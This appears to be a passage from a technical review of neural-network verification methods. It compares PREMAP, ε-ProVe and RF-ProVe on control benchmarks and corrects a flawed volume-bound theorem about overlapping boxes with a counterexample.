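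| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15 pieces, 12.8 s | 122 pieces, 0.65 s | 15 pieces, 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | 66 pieces, 32 s | 72 pieces, 2 s | 22 pieces, 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | 97 pieces, 85 s | 440 pieces, 12 s | 42 pieces, 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002 pieces, 656 s | 4,929 pieces, 260 s | 136 pieces, 66 s |

The target on Dubinsrejoin was to cover 90% of the relevant volume. RF-ProVe reached it, while ε-ProVe stopped at 85% because of memory problems and PREMAP reached 79%. PREMAP's pieces contain no wrong inputs, whereas up to 0.3% of RF-ProVe's volume was wrong in these tests.

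The paper also states a theorem that if the property fails on at most 0.5% of each box, it fails on at most 0.5% of their union. The proof treats the sum of the boxes' volumes as the volume of their union, which is correct only for disjoint boxes. The theorem can fail when boxes overlap. Suppose 16 boxes in eight dimensions each contain the same unit cube and extend slightly beyond a different side of it. If the property holds on the cube but fails throughout the extensions, and each extension fills 0.5% of its box, then every box meets the limit. But the extensions don't overlap, so together they fill 7.4% of the union.

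The correct limit is 0.5% times the average cover number over the union, which is about 14.9 in this example. We can estimate that average with the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm, because RF-ProVe's output is an explicit list of boxes.
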